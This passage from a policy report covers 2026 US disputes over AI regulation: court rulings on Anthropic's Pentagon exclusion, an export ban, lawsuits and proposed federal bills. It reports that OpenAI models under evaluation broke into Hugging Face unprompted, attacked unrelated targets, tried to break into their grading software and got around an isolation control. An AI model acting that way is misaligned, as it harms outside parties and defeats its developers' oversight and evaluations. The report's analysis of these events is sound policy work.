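| Whose conduct can be a risk? | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Was Anthropic a risk under that law? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
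| Did the Pentagon retaliate against its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did the company get a fair process? | No | Yes |

In California, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the same restrictions were in place. The day after Hegseth signed the decision, the official who had written the memorandum told the company they were "very close" to a deal. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his authority, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the power to tell agencies to stop using a product. She still found the order unlawful because he had used it to punish criticism and had given the company no fair hearing.

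The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision and noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users requested. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that much depended on the meaning of "deny". The majority took it to mean declining to allow something, so the company's motive did not matter. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion through deception.

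Under the majority's reading, a vendor that openly enforces a contract restriction can count as a supply-chain risk, just like one that hides a flaw in its software. The military has a practical reason to care about both, since a refusal in combat could be dangerous whatever the motive. But it can deal with an open restriction by choosing another supplier, which is harder to do when it doesn't know about a flaw.

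Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban, the boycott by contractors and the designation under the first law. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect, so the military and its contractors still cannot use Claude in the work it covers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

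### The temporary export ban

In June, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) refers to the order as a "temporary ban," and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter. With such a letter, the Commerce Department can tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export without first writing a general rule. A willful violation of export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

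Obama's Commerce Department used such a letter in 2014 to restrict Intel's sales of chips for Chinese supercomputers, and Biden's used one in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China. In January 2025, Biden's department also issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but Trump's department withdrew it that May. The 2026 letter went further by restricting who could use a model, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes as an unprecedented use of export law. Fable 5's users receive answers, not a copy of the model, so it is unclear whether access alone counts as an export.

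The government imposed the restrictions because of the reported way around the models' safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the restrictions had to last until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Anthropic said it disagreed with the government's handling of the matter. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and had received no detailed concerns beforehand.

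The government did not publish the letter, and a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on them. Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging them in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. It could still have argued that the letter violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's authority under the export law.

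### What private parties can do

Trump's testing order gives nobody a right to sue, and only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Private parties therefore have to use other laws. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company can sue under the computer-fraud law, provided it meets conditions such as at least $5,000 in losses within a year. It could also sue for negligence under state law without having to prove that the developer intended the break-in.

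On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits tried a much broader approach by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in a California state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face break-in, which it alleges OpenAI did not discover until days later, and lists other incidents in which models acted without human direction.

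*Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the nonprofits object to practices including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones, and the development of superintelligence. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under that law, a private plaintiff can ask a court to order a company to stop a practice or return money, but cannot seek damages.

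The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by holding in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organization can qualify if it diverts staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. Showing that the conduct is illegal will be harder because no statute forbids building superintelligence. The nonprofits must connect the work to an existing law or persuade a judge that it is unfair. California judges can also decline to decide complex questions of economic policy under this law.

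A narrower order, such as one requiring better isolation of models during tests, would be easier for a judge to write and supervise than a freeze on development. The companies could also have to hand over internal safety documents if the lawsuit survives their first attempts to have it dismissed. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

### Which powers companies can predict

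| Power | Can a company know the rule in advance? | What can a court review? | What can the president or his appointees decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under the Defense Production Act | Yes, if officials publish the criteria | Whether the act covers the demand | Whether to demand reports, and from whom |
| FTC cases | Mostly for false claims, less so for unfairness | The evidence and the FTC's reading of the law | Who runs the FTC and which cases it brings |
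| Criminal law | Mostly, though cases about AI agents are unsettled | Everything, and a jury must agree to convict | Which crimes get priority |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Not reliably | The legal basis, with deference on national security | Which suppliers are an unacceptable risk |
| Export letter | No | Constitutional claims and little else | Which models need a license, and when |

Slow court review also gives companies less protection. Anthropic won a temporary order in California within weeks, but the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on the other exclusion and left it in force in the meantime. The export letter affected every user of two models and lasted less than three weeks. A company facing such an order may do better to negotiate than to sue, even if it thinks the order is illegal.

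People usually defend such discretion by saying that officials may have to act quickly. That argument is stronger for the export letter than for the supply-chain label, because Anthropic's two restrictions were already in its contracts and the Pentagon had been negotiating over them for months. Both measures are harder for other developers to predict than anything else in the table.

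## Whether guardrails are necessary oversight or an obstacle to innovation

Trump's advisers generally argue that mandatory AI rules would slow American companies without making people much safer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies such rules would cover, now want more outside oversight and slower development of the most advanced AI. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how much regulation reduces innovation, which economists have measured in other industries. They also disagree about who should bear the risk while nobody knows how dangerous the technology is.

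### The case against mandatory rules

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's early position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his priorities as keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and making AI good for workers. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But according to Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, he also said that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

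Vance distrusted large companies that ask for safety rules, and said officials should ask whether such rules would benefit the public or the company. He also feared that governments would use them to control speech, and promised that the United States would "never restrict our citizens' right to free speech", according to AP News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

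In an April 2025 speech, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, blamed slow progress in fields such as energy on rules that began in the 1970s with good intentions and then kept tightening. If he is right, a rule that seems to impose little burden when officials write it can become burdensome later. At the UN Security Council that September, he rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

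David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, thinks developers already have good reasons to be careful. When Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September, he wrote that they were free to slow down but should not ask for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for harm from defective products. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he describes the fear of AI as "becoming a panic".

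These arguments support each other. Officials are tempted to regulate too much because voters notice an accident but not a medicine or a business that a rule prevented. Waiting lets officials learn which dangers are real, while acting early may help China catch up, protect the largest companies from competition and create powers that later officials abuse.

### The case for them

Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he conceded that regulators often lack the information they need and that an AI safety law written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the most serious risks. He had seen the problem in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, a company can easily devote 95 percent of its compliance effort to items that turn out to matter little. Anthropic had therefore supported only disclosure laws.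 Amodei now wanted laws that went further because models such as Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that the risks had arrived.

He proposed a system like aircraft certification. An outside organization would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, and the law would include protections against political favoritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

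In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in the models themselves, so that safety work could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI systems were increasingly building their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face that July. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
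2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI. In January, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants federal law to also set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

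Altman replied to the September essay the same day. In a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he later said emphasizing safety more would have a cost but be worth it. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he supported independent auditors and shared standards but did not want innovation to stop.

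*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on November 30 Altman asked for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". A regulator could not enforce that limit as worded because there is no agreed unit for how smart a system is. A law would have to use something measurable, such as a test score or the computing power used in training, and both are imperfect substitutes.

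### What the attack on Hugging Face showed

An incident in July 2026 weakened the case of critics who call the harms speculative. Two models that OpenAI was evaluating, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI but found it "mind-blowing" that the models had done it all autonomously. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*.

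Amodei describes the attackers as a large group of cooperating AI agents. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that graded their work. The attack therefore shows that a leading developer's controls can fail, and that a model can harm an outside organization without instructions from a criminal and before the public can use the model.

The attack is weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast covers March to September 2027 and depends on capabilities growing faster than defenses. We cannot estimate from one attack how often such failures will happen or how large they will be. The attack also provides very little evidence about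 biological weapons.

Nor does the attack show that any particular rule would have worked:

| Rule | What the developer would have had to do | Could the rule have prevented the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Let outsiders test each model before the public can use it | Probably not, because the attack happened during an evaluation and one of the models was unreleased |
| Incident reporting | Tell officials afterward | No, but other developers could have learned from the report |
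| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders ongoing access to training and testing | Possibly, if they had noticed the weakness and OpenAI had listened |
| Standards for isolating tests | Keep models under test off the internet and monitor them | Possibly, though OpenAI already had a control for this and the model got around it |
| Liability | Pay for the damage | Only if the expected cost had made OpenAI more careful |

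Testing whether a model is good at hacking means letting it try, so a testing requirement could make such accidents more likely if the law did not also require secure test environments. The attack is therefore a more direct argument for regulating a company's internal experiments than for giving the government power to block a release.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because legislatures are slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, which criticized Amodei's earlier preference for disclosure laws, points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and SB 53 did not pass until September 2025. If a stricter law also takes almost three years, officials who wait for a serious accident before starting on one will not have it until almost three years after the accident. Congress could shorten the delay by passing a law now whose stricter duties begin only when tests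 find a specified ability, although it would have to choose that ability well.

### How regulation has affected innovation elsewhere

Regulation can measurably reduce innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, matched companies' patents to their employment records in France, where labor laws impose extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees. Larger companies are generally more likely to patent, but the share that did so dropped just below 50 employees, where hiring a few more people would trigger the extra duties.

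The economists also found that when demand for their exports rose, most companies patented more, but companies just below the threshold responded much less. They estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduced total innovation by a little more than 5 percent. The rules mainly affected small improvements, not the most important inventions.

State AI laws have a similar threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, which gives a developer just below it a reason to stay there, but a weak one if the company is growing quickly. A developer with $480 million in revenue that doubles every year would reach $500 million in about three weeks, and few executives would give up that growth to avoid publishing a safety framework. Another difference is that the French rules were about employment, so the study could not measure any benefit from safer products.

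*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) found a much larger effect on mobile apps. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit users got from apps by about a third.

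The GDPR applied almost everywhere, so the study had no comparable group of unaffected apps, and other changes in the app market may explain part of the fall. It also did not put a value on better privacy. More importantly, the GDPR applied even to a student who collected email addresses through a free app, whereas the main duties in the frontier laws apply to a handful of very large companies. The study is therefore a better warning about broad rules, such as those for every business that uses AI in hiring, than about SB 53.

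Drug regulation is closer to what Amodei proposes, because the government can keep a drug off the market. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they sold it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after the law passed. Later research found that drug development also became less productive in Britain, which did not introduce the same requirement at the time, but that the decline was steeper in the United States. The law probably caused part of the fall, and some of the missing drugs would not have worked.

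Amodei uses drugs, cars and aircraft as models for AI regulation, yet he wants faster drug approvals and complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. Even a one-year review would outlast the commercial life of many AI models. His proposal is practical only if tests take weeks, and in that time testers could miss an ability that appears only after long use.

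### Compliance costs and large companies

The cost of an AI law depends heavily on whom it covers. California's privacy regulator narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions in 2025, and its staff then lowered their estimate of businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, according to the news site CalMatters. The staff expected that about 90 percent of the businesses covered by the first draft would not have to meet the final requirements. Those rules concern decisions about people, such as hiring, so the figures do not measure what a frontier developer spends on a safety framework.

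Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a frontier law requires ten full-time employees who cost $400,000 each and an audit that costs $2 million, for a total of $6 million a year. That is 1.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but only 0.012 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Vance is right that a fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear, but this one is unlikely to decide whether the smaller company survives.

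The effects of the GDPR give some support to the concern about competition. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors a week after the law took effect. They tended to drop small suppliers, so an index of market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this change disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

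Sacks applies the same argument to a bill that Anthropic drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he objected to the bill's definition of a frontier model, which starts at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. He expects the definition eventually to cover much smaller companies. Computing prices support his prediction. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and chips keep getting cheaper. Adding a revenue test or regularly updating the threshold would solve most of this problem.

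Critics also question why Anthropic wants regulation. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar argument based on Amodei's financial interest. However, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that Amodei has said he wants to spare smaller companies from regulatory burdens.

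His interest is a good reason to examine the wording of his proposals, but it doesn't make them wrong. A requirement to test frontier models would cost Anthropic money too. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down is more suspicious, because it would protect each company from its rivals' next product. Congress could reduce that danger by setting the limit itself, so the companies wouldn't have to negotiate one in private.

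### The race with China

Whether a rule helps China depends on what the rule delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and the government takes 30 days to review each model before release. Customers get each model a month later, but the developer can keep its researchers and computers working on the next one. The country loses some sales and early use of the technology, but little of its research lead.

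A limit on development, by contrast, could eliminate the American lead. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, but if only American companies accepted a one-year delay, a six-month lead would disappear. In January, his main objection to slowing down was that authoritarian countries would simply continue. He now proposes combining slower development with international agreements and tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. He credits chip controls with much of the existing American lead.

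That answer works only if several difficult things go right. Inspectors can count large data centers more easily than they can find out what researchers are doing inside them, and a government that fears losing the race has a reason to cheat. The argument from China is therefore strong against a unilateral slowdown, weaker against testing before release, and very weak against disclosure, because a frontier developer can publish its safety framework without delaying a model.

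Supporters of regulation can also cite competition with China. A rule that improves security may protect the American lead, because anyone who steals a model's weights gets the results of the research without paying for it. A serious accident could also turn the public against AI. Neither argument justifies every safety rule, but a government that wants to win the AI race should support some of them.

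### Rules as tools of censorship

Vance's concern about speech applies best to rules on what a model may say. If a law banned "misinformation", officials would have to decide which answers were false, and developers afraid of fines might block true but controversial ones. A law on protecting model weights gives officials much less opportunity to make such judgments.

The blocking power Amodei proposes falls between these cases. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon involves judging its answers, but on a narrow subject where the danger does not depend on anyone's politics. The greater risk is that an official who objects to a model's political answers threatens to delay it on the pretext of biological safety. Published criteria, written reasons and quick court review would make that harder. The risk would remain without a law, because officials can already pressure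 companies through contracts and export controls, as the dispute over Claude showed.

### Lawsuits or testing

Hugging Face did not develop the models that attacked it and had no say in how OpenAI tested them. Economists call such harm an externality because the party that takes the risk does not bear the whole cost. Sacks and Amodei both accept that developers should have to consider this cost, but Sacks wants courts to impose it after the harm occurs, while Amodei wants an outside tester to look for the danger beforehand.

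Liability has the advantage that a judge can consider what actually happened, and lawmakers do not have to predict every danger. It also lets a company that knows more about its product than any regulator choose the cheapest way to make it safe. Constantin notes that the European Union has chosen this approach too, with new product liability rules that apply from December 9, 2026, and treat software as a product under strict liability. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim under those rules, however, so a company such as Hugging Face could not.

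Liability works poorly when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $300 billion in damage, and could remove the risk by spending $1 billion. The expected damage is $3 billion, so the precaution is worth its cost. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If it considers only its own money, it will take the risk rather than spend the $1 billion.

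Liability can also be hard to prove, because a victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. People killed in an accident cannot sue for compensation. Liability may well be enough for small, traceable harms, but the case for testing is stronger when harm is very large or irreversible.

Sacks's concern that approval would weaken liability has some basis in law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device prevented patients from bringing many claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label even though federal officials had approved it. The rulings differed largely because Congress had written the device and drug laws differently. An AI testing law could therefore state that passing the test does not protect a developer from lawsuits.

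### Competition and outside judgment

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support developing tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Constantin reports that Sacks later responded to such requests by saying that developers who fear superintelligence can simply agree among themselves not to create it.

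His answer underestimates the number of competitors. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped, Google, Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese companies could continue and take their customers. An agreement among all the American companies would solve part of the problem, but Sacks thinks antitrust law should prevent that kind of agreement.

Some AI companies have slowed their work despite competition. Berkowitz reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow development of its Astra model because of security concerns. Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei argues that competition can encourage safety, because skilled employees choose careful companies and competitors then copy those companies' practices. Altman's promise to admit evaluators,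 made within hours of Anthropic's, fits that theory.

These examples show that a leading company can withstand a delay of several weeks, but not that it could withstand a delay of a year or that a company in fourth place would wait at all. Outsiders cannot see the delays that companies considered and rejected, so the public examples probably make the industry look more cautious than it is.

The argument for outside judgment depends less on predictions. A developer that decides whether its own model is safe has billions of dollars at stake. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with access to the company's internal records could notice what a report left out.

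However, outside evaluators may not be independent. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation organization that Amodei gives as an example. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors work for the government and have legal powers. A company that invites an evaluator can later withdraw access. A law could guarantee access and forbid retaliation. The government could also choose the evaluators, which would make them less dependent on the company but more exposed to political pressure.

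### Facts and the distribution of risk

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers can measure how long reviews take, how often models escape from tests, what companies spend on compliance and whether start-ups avoid a regulatory threshold. Many supporters of SB 53 would reconsider it if it turned out to cost frontier developers a tenth of their revenue. It would be much harder to dismiss fear of AI attacks as panic if more companies' models attacked outsiders in 2027.

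Whether a guardrail is justified depends heavily on the probability of an accident. Suppose a one-month review deprives the public of $2 billion in benefits and halves the chance of an accident that would cost $300 billion. The review is worth its cost if the original chance is above about 1.3 percent, because half of 1.3 percent of $300 billion is roughly $2 billion. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent will therefore see the review as necessary oversight, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent will see it as an obstacle to innovation. There have been too few accidents to establish which estimate is right.

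People can also agree on the figures and still disagree about the rule. If the chance of the accident is 1 percent, the review prevents $1.5 billion in expected damage and costs $2 billion, so in dollars alone it isn't worth doing. But the people who gain from an early release include the developer's investors and customers, who chose to take part, while the accident could shut down a hospital that never used the model. Someone who thinks nobody should impose a serious risk on others without their consent may still want the review.

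A delay can also harm people who, like the hospital, had no say in the decision. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, a slowdown could mean that some patients die before a treatment arrives. Amodei accepts that harm to lower the risk of disaster. Vance and Sacks give more weight to the benefits people would lose. Studies of French companies or mobile apps cannot settle whether the people harmed by a delay or those harmed by a disaster should come first.

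## Support for guardrails among politicians and voters

Both parties have politicians who want binding AI rules and others who resist them. A Republican and a Democrat together led three of the five main federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 for controlling advanced AI, though none of the five had become law by early December 2026. In surveys, majorities of both parties' voters also favor safety rules in general. In Congress, the parties differ most clearly on data centers, the buildings of computers that train and run AI models.

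Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A party split between 1s and 5s can have the same average as one full of 3s, so similar averages do not show that members agree.

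### Supporters and opponents in both parties

On most subjects, a politician who wants binding rules can find a partner in the other party:

| Subject | Republicans | Democrats and allies | What they have proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Josh Hawley, Jay Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran | Richard Blumenthal, Lori Trahan, Ted Lieu | Testing, outside audits or a power to shut models down |
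| Children | Hawley, Marsha Blackburn | Blumenthal | A ban on AI companions for minors |
| Jobs | Hawley | Mark Warner | Company reports on layoffs caused by AI |
| National security | Jim Banks | Elizabeth Warren | Priority for American buyers of advanced chips over buyers in rival countries |
| Data centers | Gabe Evans | Kathy Castor, Bernie Sanders | Limits on electricity costs; from Sanders, a halt to construction |

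A draft bill from Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, combines child-safety rules, a ban on AI companions and a federal program to evaluate advanced AI. Other Republicans have proposed narrower bills. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one from Representative Vern Buchanan and Senator Tim Sheehy against digital impersonation.

Republican governors have also defended their states' power to regulate. In June 2025, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 others asked Congress to drop the moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate dropped it days later. Other Republicans prefer lighter rules. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations.

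Among Democrats, the most visible resistance to guardrails has come from governors. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on frontier AI models in 2024, objecting that it applied to the largest models whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting. He signed a less strict bill, SB 53, a year later. Jared Polis of Colorado pressed his legislature to weaken the state's law on AI discrimination.

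Senator Brian Schatz and five other Democrats sponsored the GUARDRAILS Act in March 2026. Despite its title, the bill would cancel Trump's December 2025 policy against state AI laws without putting any standards in its place, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4216*.

Bernie Sanders, a socialist independent from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both oppose data centers, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Fortune reported that by September, candidates from both parties were distancing themselves from data centers while Trump continued to support them. In July, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026) listed several electricity bills with sponsors from both parties, including the one by Evans and Castor.

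Sanders goes furthest with his U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. A halt would limit computing power in the United States, but it would not change how developers test or secure their models, and they could build data centers abroad.

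### Five federal proposals

| Proposal | Sponsors | Scope | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department testing; no release without compliance; fines of at least $1 million a day | Not passed; last listed in a Senate committee |
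| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | The most advanced models | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown; fines of up to $20 million per violation | Introduced, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with duties that grow with the developer's size | Commerce Department rules, fines and emergency orders | Not passed; last listed in House committees |
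| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Superintelligent AI and, temporarily, all advanced AI development | A new federal agency; up to 20 years in prison | Introduced, not passed |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | None | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The government must persuade a court to block a model | Under revision; not introduced |

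The four bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to requiring a license. It would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The tests would check for risks of weaponization and loss of control, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Unusually, the bill sets a minimum fine, so a developer that ignored the law for 30 days would owe at least $30 million. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day.

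Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports the maximum fine. One supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that developers who can stop their AI agents will be able to sell them for higher-stakes work.

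A shutdown works only if somebody notices the problem, and it would not stop copies of a model that other people have downloaded or stolen.

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has written rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders' office, defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

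The ban could cover products on sale today if a court read "broad range" loosely, because current models already match people at many tasks. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason in November, makes that objection in its title. It also reports that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

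### The FRONTIER Act

The leading frontier-safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte, a California Republican, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

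- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also have a federally licensed organization assess its safety at least every six months, including the risks from models that only its own staff use.

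The licensed assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is harder than the job of auditors under Illinois law or Trump's Accord, who check whether a company's controls follow its own plans. Two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because nobody can yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe reliably.

A failed assessment would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have to describe its planned corrections within 14 days, and the assessor would then say whether they were adequate. To stop the model, the commerce secretary would need to issue an emergency order based on an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that defied the order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated it could go to prison for up to 10 years.

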